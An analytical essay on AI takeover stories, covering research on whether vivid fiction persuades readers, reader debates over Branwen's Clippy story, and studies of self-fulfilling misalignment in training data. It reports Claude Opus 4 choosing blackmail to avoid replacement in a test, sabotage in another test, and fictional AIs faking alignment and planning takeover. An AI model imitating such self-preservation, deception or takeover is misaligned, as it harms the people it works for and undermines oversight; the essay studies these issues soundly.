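*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, one of a few that have used stories or warnings about AI. Each of the 1,794 participants read one short story about a risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim and others gave statistics about many. Every story raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it more, and participants' ratings of vividness explained the difference. The most compelling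 story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It described an invented future event, while the other cases came from the news.

This is encouraging for fiction, but the post gives no effect sizes and none of the stories involved a takeover. It is also hard to focus on one victim in a story where everybody dies. Branwen's researcher could have been that victim, but Branwen drops him on Monday, days before the killing starts.

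Warnings without a story can also change people's views. Hou and colleagues included a fifth group of 97 people, who read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their views shifted substantially in one sitting. Huber, writing for the University of Zurich, describes a 2025 study in which Fabrizio Gilardi and others ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They found that reading about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

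Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings: a scholarly summary by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, with no significant difference between readings. One expert complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

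The study was too small to show much about stories. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per reading. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect that Braddock and Dillard found. Also, Aschenbrenner's scenario comes from an essay, not a work of fiction.

None of these experiments compared a takeover story with an argument that has the same premises and conclusion. "That Alien Message" would suit such a test if someone first wrote out the missing argument about escape. Researchers could then ask readers a week later what they remembered, which steps they doubted and how likely they thought the conclusion was. The last two questions matter because most research on persuasion measures only whether people came closer to agreeing with a message, and a more persuasive story does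 more harm if its message overstates the risk.

### Would a video or a sum do better?

Critch responded to the trouble with single stories by showing people a slowed-down video of a railway platform with people on it. He would ask the other person to imagine AI running all over the world 10 million times faster than humans, so that we would look almost like plants to it, and then pause the conversation for about 30 seconds while they watched. He had tried the argument on around 30 people and shown the video to about half. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, but those who saw the video spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. The trial was informal and only Critch judged the results, but it is some evidence that a picture can get people thinking without a plot.

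The video is inaccurate too. One commenter worked out that it was shot at 1,300 frames per second and played back at 50, which slows it down only 26 times. Critch's ratio is almost 400,000 times larger. The video happens to represent the present fairly well, because 26 is about half the speed advantage of OpenAI's Ultrafast mode.

An advantage of a plain calculation is that readers can change its numbers. A commenter who thought 10 million was far too high tried 100 instead and decided that the argument mostly still worked. Yudkowsky's plot doesn't work with a much lower speed ratio. At 56 times alien speed, the humans would need nearly two alien years for their century of work on proteins, which would give the aliens plenty of time to notice. A ratio that matters this much should be given to readers as a number.

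Diagrams would also have helped Branwen. His readers kept missing the nuclear war, which would have been hard to overlook in a flow chart. A chart of the takeover would have made it just as clear that his story leaves out the steps between the AI controlling a billion computers and no longer needing power stations.

Neither a calculation nor a video can provide the steps of an AI takeover. Another commenter pointed out that even a very fast AI has to act through physical processes. Moving a drone 100 times faster, for example, takes 10,000 times the energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. The commenter wanted Critch to name at least one attack that only an AI could carry out. Somebody suggested that the AI could hold thousands of conversations at once, giving each person its full attention, and hang up on anyone who wasn't convinced. It could then earn money at a thousand jobs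 and hire people to go wherever it needed a physical presence.

The first commenter agreed that this was a real advantage but still thought a world-ending revolt involved too much hand-waving and depended on too many humans. By then they were discussing a plot step by step, and the slow-motion video no longer helped. Critch still told stories too, but he used the video first.

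## How did readers treat the details, and were they right to?

Critch's readers ended up arguing about a plot step by step. Commenters on Gwern Branwen's Clippy story had been doing the same on LessWrong since March 2022, and they disagreed about the purpose of the story's many details.

Some readers took the details as support for the plot. One felt "mild existential terror" at the number of links and was impressed that every one led to a clear example of something feasible. Another said the links made the story feel more grounded. Neither mentioned a particular link, so it is hard to tell how many they opened.

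Others treated the details as claims to check. nostalgebraist couldn't work out HQU's design. He said he was reading the references more closely than he would in an average science fiction novel, because Branwen describes the story as grounded in the research literature. That seems fair, since a writer who advertises the research behind a story should expect readers to look it up.

Many readers treated the details mostly as atmosphere. jbash admitted to knowing nothing about 95% of the technology, but followed HQU's reasoning well enough to ask why it needed the world at all. When someone asked for a summary, PoignardAzur wrote one of about a hundred words, from the lucky training run to the nanomachines. It left out the batches, the cryptocurrency and LevAIthan, and the plot still made sense.

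Two commenters made fun of how easily references can make a subject look researched. Under iceman's joke about CelestAI, one quoted an invented interview, dated March 2023 and marked as a dead link, with the creator of the *My Little Pony* series. The other replied with six numbered references.

### Were the links a Gish gallop?

A commenter called Jiro described the story's links more bluntly as "a Gish Gallop." The name comes from Duane Gish, a creationist known for making so many weak points in a debate that his opponent had no time to answer them all. Refuting a weak point usually takes longer than making it, and an audience may assume that the unanswered points were good.

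habryka, who helps run LessWrong, called this plausible but asked whether any of the linked articles actually failed to support the story. He thought it better to give references for a story's implicit arguments than to leave them out. Rob Bensinger found the accusation absurd, and the two of them spent much of the exchange on what "plausible" means. habryka had meant about 1%, while Bensinger had understood something above 50%. This is worth remembering when a writer calls a takeover story plausible.

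Bensinger said he would have welcomed a more specific complaint, in which somebody opened the first three links and explained what was wrong with each. Three checks can reveal a common problem but easily miss an occasional one. If a share *f* of the links is bad, the chance of finding at least one bad link in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Three checks will find at least one bad link 88% of the time if half the links are bad, but only 27% if a tenth are. With a tenth bad, it takes 22 checks to reach 90%.

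LGS named a specific link, the one on the story's phrase about MuZero and implicit tree search. It originally led to the MuZero paper, which describes explicit search. By the time LGS commented, it led to a page on Branwen's site that collects many papers, and LGS couldn't tell which was supposed to support the phrase, so the citation was harder to check than a link to a single wrong paper.

jbash gave the best defence of the links. In a Gish gallop, the speaker keeps producing independent arguments for the same position and moves on whenever one fails. Branwen's links are more like support for the successive steps of one argument. jbash added that if people won't allow arguments with many supported steps, they can't discuss anything complicated.

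This means Branwen didn't use the trick, but it also makes his story more vulnerable to a single error. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and one is wrong, you may not reach it at all, whereas a conclusion supported by ten independent arguments would still have nine left.

### Links that appear at the end

Branwen's reader mode hides the links until the end of the page because he wanted people to dismiss the details as "made up technobabble gish galloping" before they saw the references.

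Readers can still reveal a link early by hovering over a phrase. Branwen also planned to point them to a separate annotated list of all the links. One user later reported using the page as he had intended.

Ben Pace had suggested a button instead, so that readers could guess which phrases had references before checking. Pace said that to feel confident about which design was better, he would have to send different versions of the page to different people and ask who got more out of it. Nobody in the thread reported running such a test.

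The surprise at the end can easily persuade readers of too much. A reader who thought "grokking" was a made-up word and then finds a paper about it has learned only that grokking exists, but may feel that the paper confirms the scene. The original paper is about small networks that suddenly learn rules of arithmetic, which is very different from a model discovering that it is an agent in a world.

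Hiding the links also means that most people check the story only after it has affected them, and Green and Brock found that absorbed readers notice fewer false notes. But someone who stops to open a paper in every other sentence will lose track of the plot, and Branwen's design at least gives people a reason to go back.

### The floating-point coin

Readers' most detailed argument about a single fact was over how Clippy gets its first money. Clippy exploits the way a new cryptocurrency's zero-knowledge proofs handle floating-point numbers. A zero-knowledge proof lets you show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could prove that the coins going into a private payment equal the coins coming out, without revealing how many there are.

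Floating-point numbers consist of a limited number of digits and a scale, so computers have to round them. In the most common format, 10¹⁶ + 1 comes out as 10¹⁶. A currency that rounded like this could gain or lose coins.

The cryptography researcher in the thread said that nobody uses floating-point numbers in these proofs. Practical systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long, which they can add, multiply and compare exactly. Imitating floating-point arithmetic with these whole numbers would increase the time a proof takes from a second to minutes or hours, and its size from tens of kilobytes to megabytes.

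Branwen replied that he knew this and had chosen the flaw deliberately. He argued that terrible design is normal in cryptocurrency, where one currency worth billions of dollars had used base three instead of binary. Somebody could introduce floating-point numbers by accident through a borrowed library. A scammer might want the inefficiency, because earlier scams had relied on code that was hard to follow. Branwen thought a real bug would probably be more embarrassing than his, such as an uncapitalised letter.

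The researcher and Branwen were answering different questions. The researcher was probably right about the systems people used in 2022, while Branwen needed only one badly designed currency in 20XX. That is plausible, but a writer can excuse almost any technical mistake by saying that people are careless, so the excuse is only as strong as the examples that support it. Branwen had plenty of examples of bad design but none of this flaw.

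The researcher also listed some flaws he would have used instead. One resembled a 2017 bug in the cryptocurrency Monero that would have let an attacker create unlimited coins. The choice of flaw matters little to the plot, because Clippy needs money quickly and any of these would provide it. The researcher agreed that none of his complaints was central to whether a hard takeoff is possible.

### What should one mistake do to your trust?

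He cared about the mistake anyway, because he used it to judge the author. If a writer gets the basics of your field wrong without consulting an expert, he asked, why trust the same writer on neural networks? The novelist Michael Crichton used the term "Gell-Mann amnesia effect" for the opposite habit, in which people notice that a newspaper is hopelessly wrong about their own subject, then turn the page and believe the rest.

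How much one mistake should lower your trust in an author depends on how you found it. Suppose that careful authors get 5% of their details wrong and careless ones 30%, and that you think an author is equally likely to be either. If you check one detail at random and it is wrong, the chance that the author is careless rises from 50% to 86%, because careless authors get details wrong six times as often.

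Suppose a crowd of readers checks a hundred details and somebody reports a mistake. Even a careful author would get at least one of them wrong 99% of the time, so you learn almost nothing from the report. You would need to know how many mistakes the crowd found.

The researcher's check was somewhere in between, because he had looked at the parts of the story he knew about. His check was imperfect too, since he had also complained that "Engrish" refers only to the English of Japanese speakers, and Branwen produced dictionaries that define it more broadly. Cryptography is also outside the field where Branwen was asking for readers' trust, so a mistake about coins should count less against his claims about machine learning than a mistake about MuZero would.

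One commenter thought that most of the criticism in the thread was nit-picking that missed the central claims. This is true of the argument over "Engrish", but a correction does matter to the central claim when no similar detail could replace the faulty one. Clippy could steal something else if this coin couldn't exist. But if it needed people to keep its computers running, changing how it kills them wouldn't solve the problem. By the same test, titotal's objections to the falling apple don't affect most of "That Alien Message", because Yudkowsky could have left the apple out.

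### Evidence from things that never happened

The researcher hoped nobody would "generalize from fictional evidence". Branwen agreed, calling fiction "just entertaining lies", and said he hoped people would learn from the nonfiction he had linked.

In *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 trace the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. He explained it at length in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he tried to talk about advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, and nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But they would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened on another planet.

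Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Somebody had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's abilities as if they were real. The novel could show only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, and his best forecast might or might not have been among his reasons.

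His main objection was that stories don't use probability distributions. He made the point with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real author has to choose one weapon and then make hundreds of similar choices. Once the result has a short name, such as *The Matrix*, all those choices seem like a single idea.

He imagined a scenario so specific that it takes 100 bits to pick out, which gives it starting odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence raise the odds to 1 to 4, and seven more raise them to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and people skip gathering it when they start by asking whether the future will be like a film.

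MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* reprints a summary with a simpler version of the argument. Writers invent and select events to suit their fiction, so these events are nothing like a representative sample of the real world.

Seven months after the essay, Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message". By early 2009 he had written *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella about first contact meant to illustrate points about ethics and rationality. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* he quotes a reader who agreed with him more after finishing the novella and took this as "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". Robin Hanson asked why the moral dilemmas Yudkowsky chose should lead readers to better beliefs than any other author's would.

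Yudkowsky answered that some people can't respond to a moral argument until they experience something like the situation. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* might be the only argument that could have turned such people against slavery. He admitted that writers could abuse this. If enslaved people had felt nothing, he said, the novel would have been a lie in a deeper sense than being fictional.

This defence works less well for takeover stories. Readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* could ask people who had escaped slavery whether it was as cruel as the novel suggested, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, so readers can't check these stories in the same way. Yudkowsky doesn't contradict his own essay as long as he uses his stories to show that something is conceivable, not that it is likely.

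The Clippy thread has examples of both uses. One reader suggested a defence against the particular way HQU goes wrong, and another accused the first of reasoning from fictional evidence. The first reader replied that this was only a countermeasure within the story's premises, which is harmless. The accuser went further, saying the story's point was that nearly every objection to worrying about AI fails, which a single invented case can't show.

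LessWrong users had a better argument about this over a later Yudkowsky story, in which Klurl and Trapaucius debate what they will find on a planet. They find something that closely matches examples Klurl had made up. One critic called this cheating and compared it to a story in which somebody prays and then wins the lottery. Both things happen in real life, but that story gives a false idea of how one affects the other.

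A defender offered a different comparison, in which somebody fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds. Most readers would call that story fair, because classes usually help. The defender concluded that people who disagree about whether a story is fair may be disagreeing about what usually happens in the world.

That seems right, but it means readers can't learn from the Clippy story how often a training run would end like HQU's. They would need to know that already to tell whether Branwen was being fair.

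### Why details persuade

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. For any two events,

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*),

because *A* happens whenever both happen. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the opposite, and they named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

One of their experiments involved 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so they rated the less likely scenario more than three times as high.

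The gap was smaller in a question about oil. People gave an average probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to a dramatic price rise together with the same drop. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people who read only about the drop had thought of a price rise anyway. A story may therefore raise estimates most among readers who couldn't have thought of the causes themselves.

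Psychologists have argued about the fallacy ever since, mainly about another of the 1983 problems. Students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and 85% judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics replied that the students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". In 1988 Klaus Fiedler found that far fewer people made the mistake when he asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fitted each description.

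Kahneman and one of the critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran experiments together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as referee. The fallacy persisted in some versions of the problem and disappeared in others, and the two men still explained the results differently. These disputes matter less for the Istanbul result, because each analyst saw only one version and couldn't compare it with another. This also means that no individual analyst was inconsistent.

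In 2010, Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin offered people a small payment for the right answer to the Linda problem. About a third of those working alone still got it wrong, compared with about a tenth of the groups of three. This is weak evidence that arguing about a story in the comments helps readers avoid the same mistake.

### Ten steps or twenty paths

A takeover story is a long conjunction. If it needs *n* steps, and each has probability *p* once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has probability *pⁿ*. Ten steps at 90% each give

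0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%,

and ten steps at 80% each give 11%. You can find every step of a plot quite believable and still have good reason to doubt the plot.

An author who argues from premises can state a probability for each one and multiply them. In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps with probabilities between 40% and 95%. Multiplying them gave about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. Branwen gives no probabilities for his plot, and readers would probably disagree about how many steps it has.

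The calculation can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. You can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A candidate who survives three stages is evidently stronger than you thought, so 50% is too low for the fourth. Similarly, if an AI has already found one serious flaw in widely used software, it will probably find another.

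A common defence of takeover stories is that each describes only one path among many, as Yudkowsky and Soares said about Sable. If there are twenty independent paths with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Each story could be very unlikely even if a takeover of some kind was likely. People also tend to underestimate possibilities that nobody has listed for them. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated a 58% chance that a random death was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

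The figure of 64% is flawed because the paths aren't independent. The plots by Branwen, Clymer, and Yudkowsky and Soares are quite different, but all three need an AI that acts on goals nobody intended, outwits the people who could stop it and eventually manages without human labour. If any one of these things can't happen, all three plots fail.

Suppose that twenty paths share one assumption and are otherwise independent. Each path still has a 5% chance overall in every row below.

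| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance of each path if it is true | Chance that at least one path works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |

The last column can never exceed the first, no matter how many paths there are. Critch found that people began to believe in many routes to disaster after hearing several stories. They may have been right, but several stories that share an assumption provide much weaker support than they seem to.

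### Which details could you swap?

For each detail in a story, a reader can ask what else could serve the same purpose. If there are good substitutes, the general step is more likely than the specific detail. Suppose that Clippy has five independent ways to get money quickly, including the faulty coin, and each has a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 92%, and that is the number to use when estimating how likely the takeover is. Proving that the coin couldn't exist would lower it only to 87%.

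If changing a detail would harm the story's argument, the detail is a premise, and the reader should look for evidence for it outside the story. In "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky could change the number of rows in the grid, the tentacles or the vials without harming his argument. But the argument depends on the aliens' decision to connect the humans to their Internet, because without it the humans would have stayed in the box.

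Branwen's story depends on the assumptions that training gives a model a goal it will pursue against its makers, that the model gets far ahead before anyone stops it, and that it can survive without people. He could replace the coin, the flaw in Linux and probably HQU's whole evolutionary design. His references to machine learning research mostly concern the first two assumptions, so a reader who judged the story by its number of links could easily miss how little supports the third.

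## Can stories about rogue AI make real models misbehave?

Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which very probably include the Clippy story. In that story, HQU turns dangerous partly because it reads a web page about a dangerous AI. Some early readers noticed the parallel and had different ideas about what to do.

### Proposals from 2022

A commenter on Gwern Branwen's LessWrong post thought HQU's transformation was very implausible but was still "a little nervous." Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and datasets, could reach the story, so the commenter asked Branwen to block them and to have the Internet Archive remove its copies.

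A user called Yitz suggested filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AI so that a new AI would recognise itself in them. Someone replied that this wouldn't work on HQU, which imitates Clippy only because it expects a huge reward from Clippy's plan. The reply added that HQU can't learn how to get more reward from stories about friendly AIs. Yitz then proposed a story in which the friendly AI gets an even larger reward than Clippy.

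Algon, another user, answered that a reward can have a ceiling. Suppose that HQU gets at most 1 point per turn and values each turn at a fraction γ of the one before. The most that any story could promise is then

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ),

which is 100 points if γ is 0.99. A ceiling this low would defeat Yitz's plan, but it would also make Clippy's takeover far less tempting, so Branwen's HQU presumably doesn't have one.

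A third reader, mlogan, asked why HQU wouldn't equally conclude from old posts about aligned AI that it was aligned. HQU could also behave well at first and still take over later if it discovered it was Clippy. Algon thought HQU was fairly sure what its reward was and would probably turn on its makers, though it might bargain with them or pretend to be aligned. mlogan's version isn't very reassuring either, because an AI that behaves well only until it learns more about itself would look the same as an aligned one until then.

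iceman's comment about CelestAI, the pony-loving AI from "Friendship is Optimal", seems to have been meant for models as well as people. It begins "We must all remember essential truths" and gives web addresses to fetch, with transcripts for anyone who can't process videos yet.

Most of these readers were discussing HQU, which compares expected rewards. A language model might not need to make such a comparison. If it has learned to continue text in the most likely way, and most AIs in its training text betray their makers, it might do the same because that is how AIs in the text usually behave.

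### Turner's essay

Alex Turner calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that a model trained to predict posts about AIs with bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on small models, and then have a large company try the best one. One commenter cited the Clippy story as an example.

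Some of Turner's evidence came from a method that estimates which training documents contributed most to an answer. When a model said it would prefer to keep running, the top result was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second result, a scene about an exhausted man facing a snake in the desert, had no AI in it. A model could learn about self-preservation from almost any story about someone who wants to live.

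Raemon, a LessWrong developer, expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out deception for itself, whatever people removed from its training data. Turner replied that he wasn't trying to keep deception secret. He compared his approach to training a model on more mathematics than code, which makes it more mathematically minded without hiding code from it. Raemon accepted that text about deception could make near-term models more deceptive, but didn't think this mattered much while AIs were less intelligent than humans.

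Another commenter, eggsyntax, found a real case of fiction getting into a model. Anthropic had run experiments with an invented scenario about a chicken company called Jones Foods, and an early version of Claude 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods as if the company had really been involved in its training. A made-up situation can therefore become part of a model's picture of itself, though repeating a detail from a story is much less serious than acting out its plot.

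Daniel Tan suggested testing this directly by training a small model further on Yudkowsky's writing or on short stories about misaligned AI and seeing whether it behaved worse. Turner thought quite similar evidence already existed, and was more interested in mixing gloomy text into pretraining data. He remained cautious about the theory, calling it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

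### A character with almost no description

nostalgebraist, who had been unable to work out HQU's design in 2022, gave a fuller account of how this could happen. nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, starts from the fact that a pretrained model can continue any kind of text and has no particular character. Developers then ask it to play a helpful AI assistant. When they invented this character, they said very little about who it was, so the model has to fill in the rest from whatever people have written about AI. Much of that writing predicts that the assistant will turn on us. nostalgebraist wanted developers to write a better character and then treat it with the trust they had written it to deserve.

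Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with almost everything in the essay except the claim that talking about future alignment problems has a substantial effect. Other readers thought the essay was unfair to AI safety researchers, who had worried about this for years and saw no good alternative to discussing it.

Anthropic has since described a similar theory, the persona selection model, and credits nostalgebraist among its sources. In this theory, a language model simulates a character called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. If that is right, stories about AI could affect its behavior more than their share of the training text suggests, because they describe the role the model will play.

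### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by training language models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Roughly the last 50 billion were used in "midtraining", a stage with longer and better documents.

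One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same kind of text after a filter had removed any document that mentioned terms such as HAL 9000, Skynet, MIRI, OpenAI or "LLM", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set, AIs facing a difficult choice did the wrong thing, and in the other they did the right thing. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, film plots and passages of science fiction.

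Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly pursue the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

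The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last column is for the first set of questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
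| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned examples in a short final stage | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose the misaligned option less often on both sets of questions. This result is the most relevant to the Clippy story because the filter removed text written by people. But it removed fiction, research papers and company news together, so nobody can say how much of the 14-point drop was due to fiction, let alone to takeover stories.

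The drop might also be partly an illusion. Someone who always picked the first option would score 50%, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, which pulls its score towards 50%. Suppose that a model lets position decide 20% of its answers and would otherwise choose the misaligned option 31% of the time. Its score would be

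0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%.

That is still well short of 45%, so a bias of this size wouldn't explain the whole gap.

Adding misaligned examples throughout training had surprisingly little effect. The score rose by six points to 51%, which is about chance, and didn't rise at all on the held-out questions. After post-training, this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. They say they don't have a clear explanation for several of their results, including this one.

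The same kind of examples had a much larger effect near the end of training, even though there were only about a tenth as many. Models trained this way chose the misaligned option well over half the time on both sets of questions, and remained worse than the ordinary model after post-training. This is the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. However, a story on a website is more likely to be mixed into the bulk of a model's web text than to be part of a concentrated set of examples near the end of training.

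Aligned examples made the largest difference. In many of them, an AI considers doing something wrong and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost none of these choices. The examples closely resembled the test, but they also worked on the held-out questions. They reduced average scores on ordinary ability tests by two to four percentage points.

These models are all far smaller than the leading ones, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture. A two-option question also measures which action a model selects for an AI, which may differ from how the model itself acts when it has tools and a long task. The post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how companies train models.

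A model can know how a rogue AI would behave without behaving that way itself. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same test and told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. When they asked it what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that option 99% of the time.

### Why did Claude try blackmail?

In a well-known test, Claude Opus 4 acted like a fictional AI. According to Fortune (2025), the model found out that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The scenario left it with two real options, accepting the replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually chose blackmail.

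A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) described in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic had investigated this. Anthropic considered whether post-training had rewarded such behaviour directly, or whether training for other abilities had caused it by accident. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training used conversations in which the model had no tools, so when the model could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In their account, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

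In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been partly tied to the name Claude, so without that name the model acted more like a generic AI.

Kutasov and colleagues thought the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Anthropic was a little firmer on social media. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), then mentioned only science fiction.

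Anthropic did not report training a Claude model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped, so the idea that the model learned it from science fiction is an inference. Ordinary thrillers could explain the result just as well. Human characters in thrillers often blackmail someone after learning about an affair, whereas HAL 9000 and Skynet kill people. The name test shows that the model was playing a role, but not where it learned the role.

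According to The Next Web (2026), the explanation is simple and reassuring. Claude matched a pattern from its training data, which is much less mysterious than a model having goals of its own. Even if that is true, an engineer who received the threat would be in the same trouble. Branwen had already mocked this kind of reassurance by having his narrator insist that Clippy2 only "fake-plans".

### Can friendly stories repair it?

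Anthropic also tried something close to Yitz's suggestion. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

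In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and described how the character stayed calm, set boundaries or dealt with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature helped, and any story about a kind and ethical AI might have had the same effect.

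The improvement from the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues hadn't tested. But the improvement doesn't show where Claude learned blackmail, because these stories could have helped whether the source was science fiction, thrillers or the news.

Another remedy, which used no fiction, worked even better. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which an assistant gave users careful advice about their ethical dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples in which the AI refused to misbehave had reduced it only to 15%, so the reasons given in the text seem to have mattered more than the good behaviour it showed.

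Tice and colleagues had much less success with friendly fiction than with the short, direct documents about AIs making hard choices. They added good AIs to old novels, for instance by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and they tried 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special symbol. The symbol stories helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was that character.

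Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they spent more time on the character's reasoning, and perhaps also because Claude is far more capable than a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which may be unable to apply a lesson from the Mississippi to the design of its successor. Tice and colleagues also point out that novels spend many words on scenery and other characters. Yitz's plan therefore seems workable when a developer writes and selects the stories for a particular model, but there is much less reason to think that filling the web with pleasant stories would help.

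### Should authors hide their stories?

A month before *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed with Turner's argument but asked for a prominent disclaimer. He thought people had to be able to discuss how AI might go wrong, and that the place to intervene was "in the AIs, not in the human discourse". Turner first called this too defensive, saying that public discussion would have a downside if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it. He later added a warning that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, because self-censorship would make no real difference among trillions of training tokens.

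The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has answered the same charge about that scenario. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". It expects one more story to do far more good by getting people to think about the future of AI than harm by influencing models. If experiments show otherwise, the group says, companies should clean their data.

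A single story is tiny compared with the datasets used in these experiments. The Clippy story takes a little under half an hour to read, so it is probably about 10,000 tokens long. The smallest set of misaligned examples in Tice and colleagues' study was 500 million tokens, as much text as 50,000 Clippy stories. Even Anthropic's 14 million tokens of friendly fiction would equal about 1,400. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander makes a similar point about essays on religion. He expects the average of everything ever written to outweigh any single essay, except perhaps for those who follow the "Silverbook strategy" and publish 5,000 novels. The strategy is named after Aaron Silverbook, whose project Hyperstition supplied some of the stories for Tice and colleagues' experiments.

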